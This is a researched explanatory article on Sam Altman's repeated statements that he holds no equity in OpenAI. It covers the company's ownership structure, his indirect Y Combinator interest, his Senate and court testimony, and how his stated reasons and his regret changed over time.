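# Sam Altman's public statements on holding no equity in OpenAI

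## How OpenAI was owned, and what a stake in it could mean

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. Since 2023 he has said many times that he holds no equity in the company, meaning no ownership share that would rise or fall in value with it. Chief executives of large startups almost always hold some. OpenAI's ownership is also unusual because a nonprofit controls the company, and until late 2025 its investors and staff held capped claims on future profits instead of ordinary shares. Having no equity rules out some kinds of financial interest in OpenAI, but not necessarily all.

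### From a nonprofit to a capped-profit company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its backers, including Elon Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman, pledged $1 billion, according to Semafor's *The secret history of Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and OpenAI* (2023). They received no shares in return, because a nonprofit has no owners. A board of directors runs the nonprofit for a stated purpose, which in OpenAI's case is to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) benefits humanity. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, a form that US nonprofits file every year, states that the directors are the organization's only members and that the members elect the directors, so nobody outside the board elects it.

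The founders soon found that donations would not cover the cost of computing. According to OpenAI (2024), it realized in early 2017 that AGI would take billions of dollars, and it agreed with Musk that summer that the next step was a for-profit. OpenAI says Musk then demanded majority equity, absolute control and to be chief executive, and the others refused. It published this account during a legal fight with Musk, so it is one party's version. Semafor, which spoke to eight people familiar with the events, also reported that Musk offered to take control and run OpenAI himself, but it places the offer in early 2018. Musk left the board in February 2018 and his payments stopped.

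On March 11, 2019, OpenAI announced its for-profit arm, then called OpenAI LP. OpenAI (2019) described it as a "capped-profit" company, in which investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed multiple and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board kept control. All investors and employees signed an agreement that the company's duty to its charter came first, even at the expense of their financial stake.

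For the first round of investors, the cap was 100 times the money they put in. An investment of $10 million would therefore reach the cap only after returning $1 billion, as TechCrunch calculated. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft, which invested $1 billion a few months later, was not in that first round, and that OpenAI said later investors would have different caps. OpenAI negotiated these with each investor and expected them to be lower. A forum post, *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, collects what little became public about them. Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in single digits. In 2023 the press reported that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI had not acknowledged this increase, which would double a cap in about four years.

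*How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* (Crouse, 2025) describes the legal layers between the nonprofit and the business as of September 2025. The nonprofit wholly owned a management company, OpenAI GP LLC, which controlled the for-profit side. A holding company pooled the interests of the nonprofit, employees and investors, and owned most of OpenAI Global LLC, the capped-profit company, in which Microsoft had a minority economic interest. The operating agreement advised investors to regard their money "in the spirit of a donation".

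Control and profit therefore went to different parties. In its 2023 tax return, OpenAI described the nonprofit as the governing body for the whole group, but the nonprofit had only a small investment interest in the business. Its main financial right was to the profits left over after everyone else reached their caps, and its share of the group's income that year was zero. This arrangement lasted until the recapitalization of October 2025. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that the recapitalization gave all holders ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests).

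### What staff held

Employees of the for-profit arm received profit participation units, or PPUs. Raines describes how they worked in *OpenAI isn't selling equity*. Each unit carried a right to a portion of OpenAI's future profits. OpenAI granted the units as part of a job offer, so employees did not buy them. A quarter of the grant vested, meaning it became the employee's to keep, in each of four years.

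An ordinary share in a loss-making company can still be valuable, because another firm may buy the company or the company may go public, as Uber did before it had ever made a profit. A PPU had no such fallback, so it was worth nothing if OpenAI never made a profit and the holder never found a buyer.

Outside investors occasionally bought units from staff in a tender offer, an organized sale at a set price, and OpenAI used the latest price to tell new recruits what their units were worth. In December 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that SoftBank would buy up to $1.6 billion of staff holdings at $210 per unit, and that roughly 400 current and former employees stood to benefit. Fortune called the holdings restricted stock units, the usual name for staff shares at technology companies. PPUs were not strictly shares, but they worked much like shares for an employee who could sell them.

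Tax law has a broader name for this kind of instrument, a profits interest. OpenAI noted in its 2023 return that such interests have a liquidation value of $0 on the day of the grant, meaning that a new holder would receive nothing if the company closed that day and paid out what it owned. The holder gains only from what happens afterwards, and so has a financial reason to want the company to grow.

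### Why chief executives usually hold equity

Altman, already wealthy from other startup investments, took no equity when OpenAI created the for-profit arm in 2019. Semafor reported this in March 2023, citing people familiar with the matter, and credited the technology news site The Information with the first report. The decision put off some potential investors, who worried that Altman saw no upside in the project.

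Their worry comes from how startups normally pay their leaders. A salary arrives whether or not the company does well, but shares are worthless if it fails and can be worth a fortune if it succeeds. Investors' returns depend on the company in the same way, and they call owning such a stake having "skin in the game", as Goldman, Hays and Kopytoff (2024) explain in *Why investors want startup founders to own equity*. Andy Harrison, a venture capitalist at S32, told them that investors would typically be concerned about a chief executive whose interests did not match their own.

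Founders can hold large stakes. Jody Thelander, who runs a compensation consultancy, told Goldman and colleagues that the median stake is around 6.5% for male founders whose companies have raised more than $90 million. Mark Zuckerberg owned 28.2% of Facebook when it filed to go public. A founder's percentage tends to shrink as new investors come in, but the stake's value can still rise.

OpenAI had a particular reason to be wary of this incentive. In its 2019 announcement, it said that it might merge with another organization that shared its values, to avoid a competitive race, even if investors got reduced payouts or none. A chief executive with a large holding would lose money by that choice. Tracy Barba, an ethicist at Santa Clara University who works on venture capital, made the broader point to Goldman and colleagues that investors and company leaders may come to put financial returns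 ahead of the technology's long-term effects, a shift that OpenAI's nonprofit existed to prevent. A leader without shares still has other incentives, including reputation, power and investments elsewhere.

### Four meanings of "a stake"

In the statements and the reporting on them, "stake", "equity" and "ownership" can refer to any of these:

- Direct equity is a share in the company that a person holds in their own name. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, disclosed a stake of nearly $30 billion in May 2026, according to a Reuters report that the House Oversight Committee (2026) cited in a letter to Altman.
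- A PPU is a claim on future profits. An OpenAI researcher who joined in 2021 would have had some.
- An indirect interest is exposure through a fund or firm that itself holds a share. Altman has one in OpenAI through Y Combinator (YC), the startup investor he led from 2014 to 2019.
- Legal control of a vehicle can come without any claim on its profits. Altman was for a time the legal owner of the OpenAI Startup Fund, a fund from which, OpenAI said, he would gain nothing.

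OpenAI spokesperson Steve Sharpe said that Altman held no PPUs, Massa and Galpotthawela (2024) reported in *OpenAI's $86 billion valuation isn't even part of Sam Altman's fortune*. The tax returns are compatible with that but cannot confirm it. OpenAI stated that three of the thirteen officers and directors on its 2023 list took part in an equity-based pay arrangement made up of profits interests, but it did not name them, although the form calls for their names.

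The size of an indirect interest in a company is the person's share of a fund multiplied by the fund's share of the company. For example, someone who owns 2% of a fund that owns 1% of a company has an indirect interest of 0.02%, worth $20 million if the company is worth $100 billion. (These figures are invented, not Altman's.) The company's own list of holders would show the fund but not the person.

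The Startup Fund invested in other young AI companies, such as the legal software maker Harvey, rather than in OpenAI itself. OpenAI launched it in late 2021, and by May 2023 it had $175 million in commitments, with Microsoft among the outside investors. Axios' *Sam Altman owns OpenAI's venture capital fund* (2024) revealed that Altman owned the fund, not OpenAI or its nonprofit. A spokesperson told Axios that putting it in his name had been the quickest way to start, and that the company had always intended this to be temporary. The arrangement was still risky. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days, and OpenAI did not answer when Axios asked whether he could have kept the fund if he had not returned.

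Massa and Galpotthawela found from regulatory filings that Altman owned more than 75% of the fund. Sharpe told them that Altman had put in none of his own money and would not profit from its gains. A filing of March 29, 2024 ended his ownership and control, according to Reuters' *OpenAI removes Sam Altman's ownership of its Startup Fund* (2024). In a statement carried by Quartz, OpenAI repeated that he had never had a financial interest in the fund. The filings establish who owned the fund, but the evidence about who would have received its gains comes only from OpenAI.

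### Disinterested directors

A disinterested director is a board member with no personal financial stake in what the board decides. This matters at OpenAI because the nonprofit's board, on which Altman has sat for most of the company's history, had to choose between the charity's purpose and the interests of people who had put money or work into the business. The clearest example is deciding how much to pay out to investors and employees, because a director who holds a share of the payout is voting on how much they themselves receive. If most directors hold nothing, those who do cannot win a vote by themselves.

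Fortune (2026) explains that directors of a charitable nonprofit may not take a share of its earnings, but the rules are less clear when the nonprofit owns a business. Investors in such a business usually cannot sit on the nonprofit's board or elect its members. Under a rule OpenAI wrote in 2019, only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes in the partnership at one time, and only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

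The rule limited how many directors could hold stakes and did not single out the chief executive. The board had eight members in March 2019, so up to three could hold stakes. Three of the eight were employees: Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. So Altman could have taken equity within the rule, provided that no outside director held any, but he would have lost his vote on the conflicted decisions.

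A director who holds no equity in OpenAI can still have a financial interest in its decisions. In its letter, the House Oversight Committee cited press reports that Altman had proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which he had invested $375 million in 2021. The proposed deal would have raised Helion's valuation more than sixfold. In a decision like that, his financial interest lies with Helion, regardless of the size of his stake in OpenAI.

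### Altman's pay

Altman draws a small salary. For 2023, OpenAI reported $64,957 in pay and $11,044 in other compensation, a total of $76,001. His total for 2022 was $73,546, according to Fortune (2024), which estimated his wealth to be at least $2 billion.

OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, which Altman signed in November 2025, shows his pay almost unchanged at $65,638. His other compensation rose to $48,036, for a total of $113,674. OpenAI did not itemize the increase. According to the same return, several outside directors each received $140,000 and worked about five hours a week for the nonprofit.

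### The statements in order of date

- May 2023: testimony at a US Senate hearing.
- 2023 to 2025: interviews and online posts about his lack of equity.
- September 2024: remarks to OpenAI staff about a reported 7% stake.
- 2026: testimony in court.
- 2026: an interview that bears on the earlier statements.

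## Testimony to the Senate and in court, and the Y Combinator interest

Altman has answered questions about his stake in OpenAI under oath at least twice. In May 2023, he told the US Senate he had no equity in the company. Three years later, he confirmed in federal court that he has an indirect interest in it through Y Combinator. He had not mentioned this interest to the senator who asked about his earnings.

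### The exchange with Senator Kennedy

The hearing took place on May 16, 2023, before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee considering how to regulate AI. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, swore in all three, according to the rush transcript published that day (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). He had just introduced Altman as a former president of Y Combinator, but did not mention that Y Combinator had money in OpenAI.

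John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, asked each witness which rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day. Altman proposed a licensing agency, safety tests and independent audits. Kennedy asked whether Altman was qualified to administer such rules, and Altman said he loved his current job.

Kennedy then asked, "You make a lot of money. Do you?" Altman began, "I make no", then broke off and said, "I get paid enough for health insurance. I have no equity in OpenAI." Kennedy had asked about money in general, and Altman brought up equity himself. His remark about pay loosely described his salary, which was more than health insurance costs but very small for the head of such a company. He made the statement about equity in the present tense and without qualification.

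Kennedy said, "Really?" and told Altman that he needed a lawyer. Altman asked, "I need a what?" and Kennedy answered, "a lawyer or an agent", joking that Altman should have someone negotiate a better deal for him. Altman replied, "I'm doing this cuz I love it," and Kennedy's turn ended.

The joke makes sense only if Altman had little or nothing to gain from OpenAI's growth. Kennedy therefore seems to have taken the answer to mean more than that Altman held no shares in his own name, and Altman did not correct him.

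### The cross-examination of May 2026

The subject came up again in Musk's lawsuit, which accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission to enrich themselves. Altman testified in Oakland, California, on May 12, 2026. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, opened his cross-examination by asking whether Altman was completely trustworthy. "I believe so," Altman replied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). The Mendocino Voice (2026), a local news site, reported his answer as "I think so". The difference is trivial, but it is a reason not to rely on the exact wording of quotes that reporters took down in court that day.

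Molo listed former colleagues who had accused Altman of lying or misleading them, and later turned to the Senate hearing. The Mendocino Voice reported that he challenged the truthfulness of Altman's Senate testimony because Altman had denied having equity without disclosing his indirect interest. Altman confirmed in court that he holds an indirect interest through Y Combinator.

Tech Brew, a business newsletter, described this as a suggestion that Altman had misled the Senate, adding that he had told senators he had no equity stake "when, it now appears, he did". That goes further than the testimony, because Altman admitted only to an indirect interest. Two days after he testified, The Star's *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) still reported that he held no direct equity. Altman's lawyers filed a brief accusing Molo of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations"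 during the cross-examination. Both sides agreed that Altman had an interest through YC, but they disagreed over whether leaving it out in 2023 had been dishonest.

Altman also told the jury that he contributed $3.75 million to the nonprofit when it started, and later gave employees "a multiple of that" in equity interests he held. Bloomberg Government does not name the companies involved. The gifts date from OpenAI's early days, when it was a nonprofit without shares, so they were most likely holdings in other companies. They are not evidence that he once had OpenAI equity and gave it up.

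The jury rejected Musk's suit on May 18 after deliberating for a couple of hours. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Mike Isaac, who reported on the case for The New York Times, told PBS (2026) that the statute of limitations was a key point, because Musk had left OpenAI in 2018 and sued after the three-year limit had passed. The jury did not rule on the merits of his claims, and Musk said he would appeal.

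The verdict therefore did not resolve any question about the Senate testimony. A ruling on the merits might not have either, because Musk was suing over what had happened to the charity. Molo used Altman's Senate answer to attack his credibility as a witness.

### When the interest became public

YC has had ties to OpenAI almost from the start. According to the technology writer John Gruber, YC Research, an offshoot of YC, provided seed money in 2016, while Altman was running YC. OpenAI was then a nonprofit and had no shares to give in return, so YC's present stake presumably comes from a separate investment in the for-profit arm.

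The earliest firm date for public knowledge of Altman's interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator (YC) is June 22, 2023, five weeks after the Senate hearing. On that day, Robison (2023) reported on Altman's appearance at a technology conference in *Sam Altman says he doesn’t need equity in $27 billion OpenAI*. Robison reported that Altman had said he held no stake, as he had told The New York Times in March, and that he stood to gain only an "immaterial" fraction of an initial investment through YC.

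OpenAI may have disclosed the interest before May 16, 2023. A witness in Musk's suit said in a deposition that the company's website had mentioned it "for as long as I can remember", according to Rude Vulture's *Open AI CEO Claimed He was Doing It Because He loves it*. Rude Vulture, a minor site, does not name the witness, who could not recall when the board first learned of the interest. The remark includes no date, so it does not establish that the disclosure came that early. Even if it did, Kennedy would have learned of the interest from the website only if he or his staff had read the notice.

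By December 2023 OpenAI was using the phrase "small investment", which Marcus quoted in an essay that month. The phrase describes the amount originally invested, which can grow into a large holding in a company that grows as fast as OpenAI. After the recapitalization, OpenAI rewrote the page describing its structure, and the current version no longer mentions the YC interest.

In a Vanity Fair interview published in October 2026, Altman said that he had "this tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old YC investment (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*). He also said that he regretted not taking equity. He gave no figure when he called the interest "immaterial" or when he called it "tiny."

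### How much it could be worth

The value of Altman's interest through YC depends on YC's share of OpenAI and Altman's share of YC's holding. Gruber wrote in May 2026 that YC owned about 0.6% of OpenAI. He got the figure from one unnamed person who knew several OpenAI investors, so it is plausible but unconfirmed. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, a 0.6% stake would be worth about $5.1 billion.

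Altman's share of that holding is not public. The table shows what his share would be worth at 1% or 5%, which are illustrations, not estimates. The table also uses Gruber's 0.6% for two earlier valuations, although YC's share was probably larger then, before later investors came in.

| OpenAI's valuation | YC's holding at 0.6% | Altman's part if 1% | Altman's part if 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $27 billion (June 2023) | $162 million | $1.6 million | $8.1 million |
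| $86 billion (December 2023) | $516 million | $5.2 million | $25.8 million |
| $852 billion (May 2026) | $5.1 billion | $51 million | $256 million |

On these assumptions, Altman's indirect share of OpenAI would be 0.006% or 0.03%. "Tiny" is a fair word for either, and even the higher would be worth less than a hundredth of Brockman's stake of nearly $30 billion. The dollar amounts are harder to dismiss. The Star cited a Forbes estimate of $4 billion for Altman's net worth in May 2026. An interest of $51 million would be a little over 1% of that, and $256 million would be about 6%. If his share of YC's holding were as high as 20%, he would have about $1 billion in OpenAI.

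The terms of the interest have also changed since 2023. When Altman called it immaterial, OpenAI still capped its investors' returns. In October 2025, ordinary shares with no cap replaced the capped interests. A description that was accurate in June 2023 could therefore be out of date by 2026, even if Altman had bought nothing since.

### Marcus's charge of a half-truth

Gary Marcus, who had been sworn in alongside Altman, made the case against the Senate answer more than two years before Molo did. In *not consistently candid*, he wrote that "I have no equity in OpenAI" was "only half the truth". As far as Marcus knew, Altman held no direct equity, but Altman owned part of YC, which owned part of OpenAI. Marcus argued that Altman, as a former president of YC and the chief executive of OpenAI, must have known this and should have disclosed it. He guessed that the interest was worth tens of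 millions of dollars and called on Altman and OpenAI to publish the value.

Marcus was writing in December 2023, shortly after the board had dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid", and he presented the Senate answer as evidence that the board had been right. He had started looking into the matter after WIRED reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy $51 million of chips from Rain, a startup in which Altman had a stake. Marcus added that Altman should also have told the Senate about that deal if he was already working on it in May.

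His guess about the value looks high but not impossible. If YC held 0.6% of OpenAI when it was valued at $86 billion, Altman would have needed about 4% of YC's holding for his interest to be worth $20 million, and nearly 10% for it to be worth $50 million.

Marcus also recalled Kennedy asking about Altman's stake in OpenAI, but in Hendrix's transcript Kennedy asked whether Altman made a lot of money. The transcript's wording helps Marcus's argument. An interest held through a fund is a way to make money from OpenAI, whether or not it is called equity, so an answer limited to equity did not fully address the question.

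In Altman's defense, his words were true in their ordinary sense. A person who owns part of a fund does not own the shares in its portfolio, and people with retirement savings in an index fund would not usually say they hold equity in Apple. The interest was probably also small compared with the rest of his fortune. At the June 2023 valuation, even 5% of YC's holding would have been worth about $8 million. Massa and Galpotthawela reported that the Bloomberg Billionaires Index put his wealth at $2 billion or more in March 2024. A few million dollars would hardly explain why he ran the company. He also acknowledged the interest publicly within five weeks of the hearing, which is not what someone determined to hide it would do.

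Marcus is still right that the answer was incomplete. Altman had sworn to tell the whole truth, and he left Kennedy with the impression that OpenAI's success would bring him no money. He could have prevented this by adding that he had a small interest through YC. The argument based on the size of that interest is also hard for outsiders to assess, because only Altman and those who run the fund are in a position to know the figure. Molo's suggestion that Altman misled the Senate fairly describes the effect on Kennedy, but it is much weaker as a claim about intent, because the reports of the trial contain no direct evidence that Altman meant to mislead.

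### The Startup Fund and "no financial interest"

Altman told the Senate that he had no equity in OpenAI. Helen Toner, one of the four directors who voted to dismiss him in November 2023, has attributed a broader claim to him. In a 2024 podcast interview, she said that he constantly claimed to be "an independent board member with no financial interest in the company" but never informed the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. The quoted words are her summary of what he told the directors, and no document in which he uses them has become public.

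The distinction mattered because OpenAI's 2019 rule barred directors with a financial stake from voting on conflicted decisions. The published version of the rule does not specify whether an interest held through a fund counts as a stake.

According to the deposition that Rude Vulture reported, entrepreneurs and investors at a gathering asked Adam D'Angelo, another director, about possible conflicts of interest in the fund. He raised the question with his colleagues, and in the exchange that followed they learned that Altman owned the fund, the witness said. The witness also found it strange that OpenAI classed Altman as an independent director, since he was its chief executive.

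Regulatory filings support Toner's statement that Altman owned the fund, which he did until the spring of 2024. Control then passed to Ian Hathaway, who had helped manage the fund since 2021, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman has handed over control of OpenAI startup fund*. By then the fund had more than $325 million in gross assets.

If OpenAI's account is right, Altman controlled the fund but had no financial interest in it. That account does not address Toner's main complaint, that he had not told the board. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the dismissal, wrote in The Economist that they did not accept the claims that Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, had made about events at OpenAI. They said they had found Altman "highly forthcoming". They rejected the claims only in general terms, and they were not on the board when Toner says Altman kept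 his ownership of the fund from it.

Owning the Startup Fund would not give Altman a stake in OpenAI, because the fund invested in other companies, so it does not contradict his Senate testimony. His interest through Y Combinator is better evidence against a claim of "no financial interest", because he has confirmed it and its value rises with OpenAI's. If he told the board he had "no financial interest" without mentioning YC, that was untrue, however small the interest was.

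Altman's largest known financial interests in OpenAI's decisions are his stakes in companies that have done business with it. At the trial, Molo showed the jury a document listing Altman's holdings in nine such companies. The Star reported that they were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, including $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion and $633 million in a financial software company. Altman testified that he had fully disclosed these conflicts and recused himself where appropriate. The Helion stake alone is worth more than six times what his YC interest would be if he had 5% of YC's holding.

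## Interviews and posts: his reasons, and his regret

In interviews and online posts, where he was not under oath, Altman has given three reasons for holding no equity: he already had enough money, the nonprofit's board needed a majority of directors without a stake, and he loved the work. He later came to regret the choice. In June 2023 he joked about taking a single share, and by October 2026 he was calling his refusal to take equity a mistake that had destroyed trust.

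### Enough money

On June 22, 2023, Altman answered a question about his lack of equity in OpenAI at the Bloomberg Tech Summit in San Francisco. He said that he had "enough money" and that this idea was hard to get across to other people, Robison reported. He added that he still got "a lot of selfish benefit" from running OpenAI, by which he meant having an impact, being in the room for interesting conversations and leading an interesting life. He had told the Senate only that he loved the job. The longer answer is more informative because in it he described what he gets from OpenAI instead of money, and some of that is influence.

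He also said he had wondered whether to "just take one share of equity" so that he would never have to answer the question again. At this stage he was complaining about the question rather than saying he had made the wrong choice.

Two estimates of his wealth differ widely, but both support the claim that he had enough without a stake in OpenAI. Forbes put his fortune at $1.1 billion in late 2024, mostly from stakes in the payments company Stripe, the social network Reddit and Helion, according to NBC Connecticut's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman makes $76,000 a year, doesn't own any equity*. Fortune (2024) cited Business Insider's estimate that he had holdings in more than 400 companies, worth over $2.8 billion in total. Altman also owned about $90 million of real estate and had made more than $43 million from the 2012 sale of Loopt, a location-based social network.

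Altman's investments could still make him richer while he drew a small salary at OpenAI, and some were in companies that did business with it. Having "enough money" explains why he could afford to turn down equity, but not why he did, since plenty of billionaires take equity they don't need.

### The board's rule

In May 2024, six months after the board dismissed and reinstated him, Altman appeared on All-In, a podcast hosted by technology investors. When one of the hosts began to ask about his position, Altman interrupted to say he wished he had taken equity so that he never had to answer this question. His words come from a machine transcript of the episode, *In conversation with Sam Altman*, so small details may be wrong. The hosts asked why the board did not give him a large grant of stock options, and one suggested "five points", or 5% of the company. At OpenAI's December 2023 valuation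 of $86 billion, that would have been worth $4.3 billion.

Altman said he originally took no equity mainly because the nonprofit's board needed "a majority of disinterested directors", though he also called going without it "nice" for motivation. He had thought this was fine because he did not need equity "right now", leaving open the possibility that he might take some later.

Robison had already reported in June 2023 that Altman initially held no stake in order to keep a majority of the board independent. But on All-In, Altman ranked his reasons, with board independence first.

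NBC Connecticut's account of the podcast says that OpenAI needed a mostly disinterested board to qualify for nonprofit status, and that Altman felt he had to show he could keep his personal and professional interests apart. In the transcript he mentioned neither and spoke only of what the board needed, which fits OpenAI's own 2019 limit on directors with stakes. The source of the requirement matters because OpenAI could rewrite its own rule or change the size of its board, but it could not change the law on nonprofits.

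### Counting the directors

The board's makeup shows how much the rule constrained him. In November 2023, three of its six members worked for OpenAI (Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever) and three did not (Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley).

The count depends on who held equity, and the public evidence on that is incomplete. Brockman, who disclosed his stake in 2026, very probably had one in 2023 as a co-founder and long-standing employee. Sutskever's stake is inferred from his job, since OpenAI normally gave its staff PPUs. The three unnamed holders of profits interests in OpenAI's 2023 tax return could include both men. The table assumes that Brockman and Sutskever held stakes and that no outside director did.

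| Board | Directors | Without a stake | Majority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019, Altman without equity | 8 | 6 | Yes |
| March 2019, Altman with equity | 8 | 5 | Yes |
| November 2023, Altman without equity | 6 | 4 | Yes |
| November 2023, Altman with equity | 6 | 3 | No |
| November 2023, Altman with equity and one more outside director | 7 | 4 | Yes |
| November 2023, Altman with equity but off the board | 5 | 3 | Yes |

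Altman's explanation fits the board of November 2023. If he had held equity, only three of the six directors would have been disinterested, one short of a majority.

This explanation works less well for 2019, when he made the choice, because the board was larger then and had room for him as a third director with a stake. He would have taken the last such place, though, and may have wanted to leave a margin. The limit on such directors fell to two when the board shrank to six, but he did not say on the podcast that he was planning for a smaller board.

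In 2023, the directors could also have elected one more outsider to restore the majority, or Altman could have taken equity and left the board while staying on as chief executive. He might have had good reasons to reject the second option, but the rule only prevented him from holding equity while he was a director on a board with that membership.

His indirect interest through Y Combinator weakens the argument further. If that interest counted as a stake, Altman was not disinterested even without equity, and the November 2023 board had only three disinterested directors out of six. OpenAI must therefore have treated the interest as too small or too remote to count, or else its board was in breach of the rule. If it ignored interests held through funds but counted every share in a director's own name, the one share Altman joked about would have ended the board's disinterested majority, while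 a Y Combinator interest possibly worth millions of dollars did not. Such a rule is easy to apply but is a poor test of whether a director stands to gain.

One of the All-In hosts raised a different kind of conflict, suggesting that the old board had distrusted Altman because he was pursuing so many deals outside OpenAI, including talks with the former Apple designer Jony Ive about a device and a plan for chip factories. Altman replied that OpenAI would get the equity in such companies. After he left, the hosts treated this as news.

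His answer covered ventures that OpenAI had not yet announced, but not companies he had already backed, such as the chip startup Rain. Palazzolo reports in *OpenAI Acquired Patents from Altman-Backed AI Chip Startup Following Failed Acquisition* that OpenAI later bought patents from Rain after an attempt to acquire the company failed. In such a deal, his lack of OpenAI equity does not make him disinterested, and it may even worsen his conflict of interest. If OpenAI paid too much, he would gain as an investor in the seller and lose almost nothing as an owner of the buyer.

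### A dream job and a tone-deaf argument

Altman returned to the subject in December 2024, when Andrew Ross Sorkin interviewed him at The New York Times' *DealBook Summit* (2024). This time he talked mostly about the work. He said running OpenAI was his "childhood dream job" because he got to work on AGI with the smartest researchers in the world, and he thought people should at least be able to understand that this was worth more to him than additional money. He also said that, if he could go back, he would have taken "just some little bit" of equity, again to avoid the question.

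This is slightly different from his 2023 claim that he had enough money, which would mean he had little to gain from equity. Preferring the job to more money explains why Altman would work without equity, but it gives him no reason to refuse it. Nobody was asking him to choose between the job and equity, and Brockman had both.

NBC Connecticut reported that Altman said at the summit he took no equity when OpenAI launched in late 2015. No one at the nonprofit did, and the decision that needs explaining dates from 2019. Altman also acknowledged that his choice had alarmed investors, some of whom took it as a sign that he did not expect OpenAI to succeed.

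In the autumn of 2025, Altman reportedly wrote on X that taking equity would have led to fewer conspiracy theories, and that it had been tone-deaf of him to argue that he already had enough money. The exchange reportedly followed a Reuters report about a possible stock-market listing of OpenAI. On November 3, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) covered Altman's response to that report. Altman said he assumed OpenAI would go public someday, but that it had no date in mind and the board had made no decision. A listing would put a public market price on everyone's holdings, so it was a natural time to ask what Altman stood to make.

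The remark about conspiracy theories repeated what he had said on All-In, that people would have an easier time with him if he simply said he was trying to make a trillion dollars. His criticism of his own argument was new. "Tone-deaf" describes how the argument sounds to people who do not have enough money, and does not mean that it was false. In the post he blamed himself for how he had put the argument, though as recently as the podcast he had blamed his listeners, saying that it was "so deeply unimaginable" to people that someone might not need more money.

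### A choice that destroyed trust

Altman gave his most negative assessment in an interview with Mark Guiducci of Vanity Fair, recorded on September 11, 2026 and published on October 5. Dina reported that he said refusing equity had been a mistake, because most people do not think about the world that way, and called it a "big trust-destroying thing". He said he used to be very motivated by money and still liked nice things, but there was no more "stuff" he wanted, so he wished he had just taken the stock. He seems to have meant that the money would have made little difference to his life, so refusing it had gained him nothing and made people trust him less. Vanity Fair disclosed on air that its parent company, Condé Nast, has a content deal with OpenAI.

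Altman is partly right about trust. The All-In hosts told him that his position raised questions about his real motivation, and one of them moved straight on to his side deals. If he had owned 5% of OpenAI, the answer would have been obvious. People are used to executives who want their shares to go up, and know how to discount what such executives say.

But for years having no equity also helped him. A former OpenAI employee told Fortune (2024) that Altman had long used it as a sign of the company's "do-good" strategy. In the Senate, it had prompted a friendly joke. It became a liability partly because his Senate answer left out his YC interest, which he could have mentioned without owning any shares.

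The people who dismissed him in 2023 also had other complaints. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI* (Farrow and Marantz, 2026) reports that Sutskever compiled about seventy pages of messages and documents for his fellow directors, alleging that Altman had misrepresented facts to executives and the board and had deceived them about safety protocols. The first item on a list of Altman's patterns of behavior was "Lying". Owning equity would not have answered any of these charges. It also doesn't protect an executive from suspicion about money. Brockman held a large stake, and Musk accused both him and Altman of enriching themselves.

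Altman now regrets taking no equity, but that choice makes another thing he told Guiducci easier to believe. He promised that OpenAI would put its mission first after going public, and when Guiducci asked what would happen if missed profit targets drove the share price down, he said, "Then it falls." A chief executive with 5% of an $852 billion company would lose more than $4 billion if its shares fell by a tenth. Altman would lose money only through his YC interest.

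### Whether the reasons fit together

The three explanations are compatible because they answer different questions. The board rule is a reason not to hold equity, his wealth explains why giving it up was little sacrifice, and his enthusiasm for the work explains why he does the job without it. The explanation that has changed least is his enthusiasm, from "I'm doing this cuz I love it" in the Senate to "the most interesting and most impactful job in the world", in Dina's paraphrase of the 2026 interview. He still says that he needs no more money, although he has disowned it as a public argument.

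The board reason is harder to reconcile with his regret, because if the rule had prevented him from taking equity, he would have had no choice to regret. When he says he should have taken some, he implies that he could have, and the count for 2019 suggests he was right. In that case the rule was a reason to refuse equity but did not prevent him from taking it, and "mostly" overstates its force. He could reply that he now wishes he had taken equity and asked the board to adjust, for example by adding an outside director. That would be consistent with his regret, but his refusal would still have been a choice.

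### Money or power

In March 2023, before any of these interviews, Paul Graham, who co-founded YC and mentored Altman, suggested another motive. The New York Times asked him why Altman was working on something that would not make him richer. Graham gave two answers. He said that many people do so once they have enough money, as Altman probably did, and that "he likes power." Robison quoted the second answer.

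Guiducci put the same idea to Altman in 2026, asking whether he did the job for power. Altman said that this "would be closer to true", and then spoke of having an impactful job and leaving a mark. This was a partial admission, in milder words than Graham's. He had said something similar in June 2023, when the "selfish" benefits he listed included impact and a place in important conversations, since a person who wants those things wants some kind of power.

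Less than three weeks before the Vanity Fair recording, Altman told the podcaster David Senra that he feared a handful of companies or people might end up controlling AI, leaving everyone else without a say. He wanted people "to deeply control the future", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). Altman can want influence and still oppose its concentration in a few hands, but he runs one of the companies that could bring that about, so his interest in power matters more to the public than his interest in money.

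Having no equity does little to limit that power, because his authority at OpenAI comes from his positions as chief executive and director. Declining equity preserved some of that authority, since the 2019 rule would otherwise have barred him from voting on decisions involving a conflict of interest. He did not mention this when he explained the rule on All-In, and it may have played no part in his thinking.

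## Remarks to staff about a reported 7% stake, and what followed

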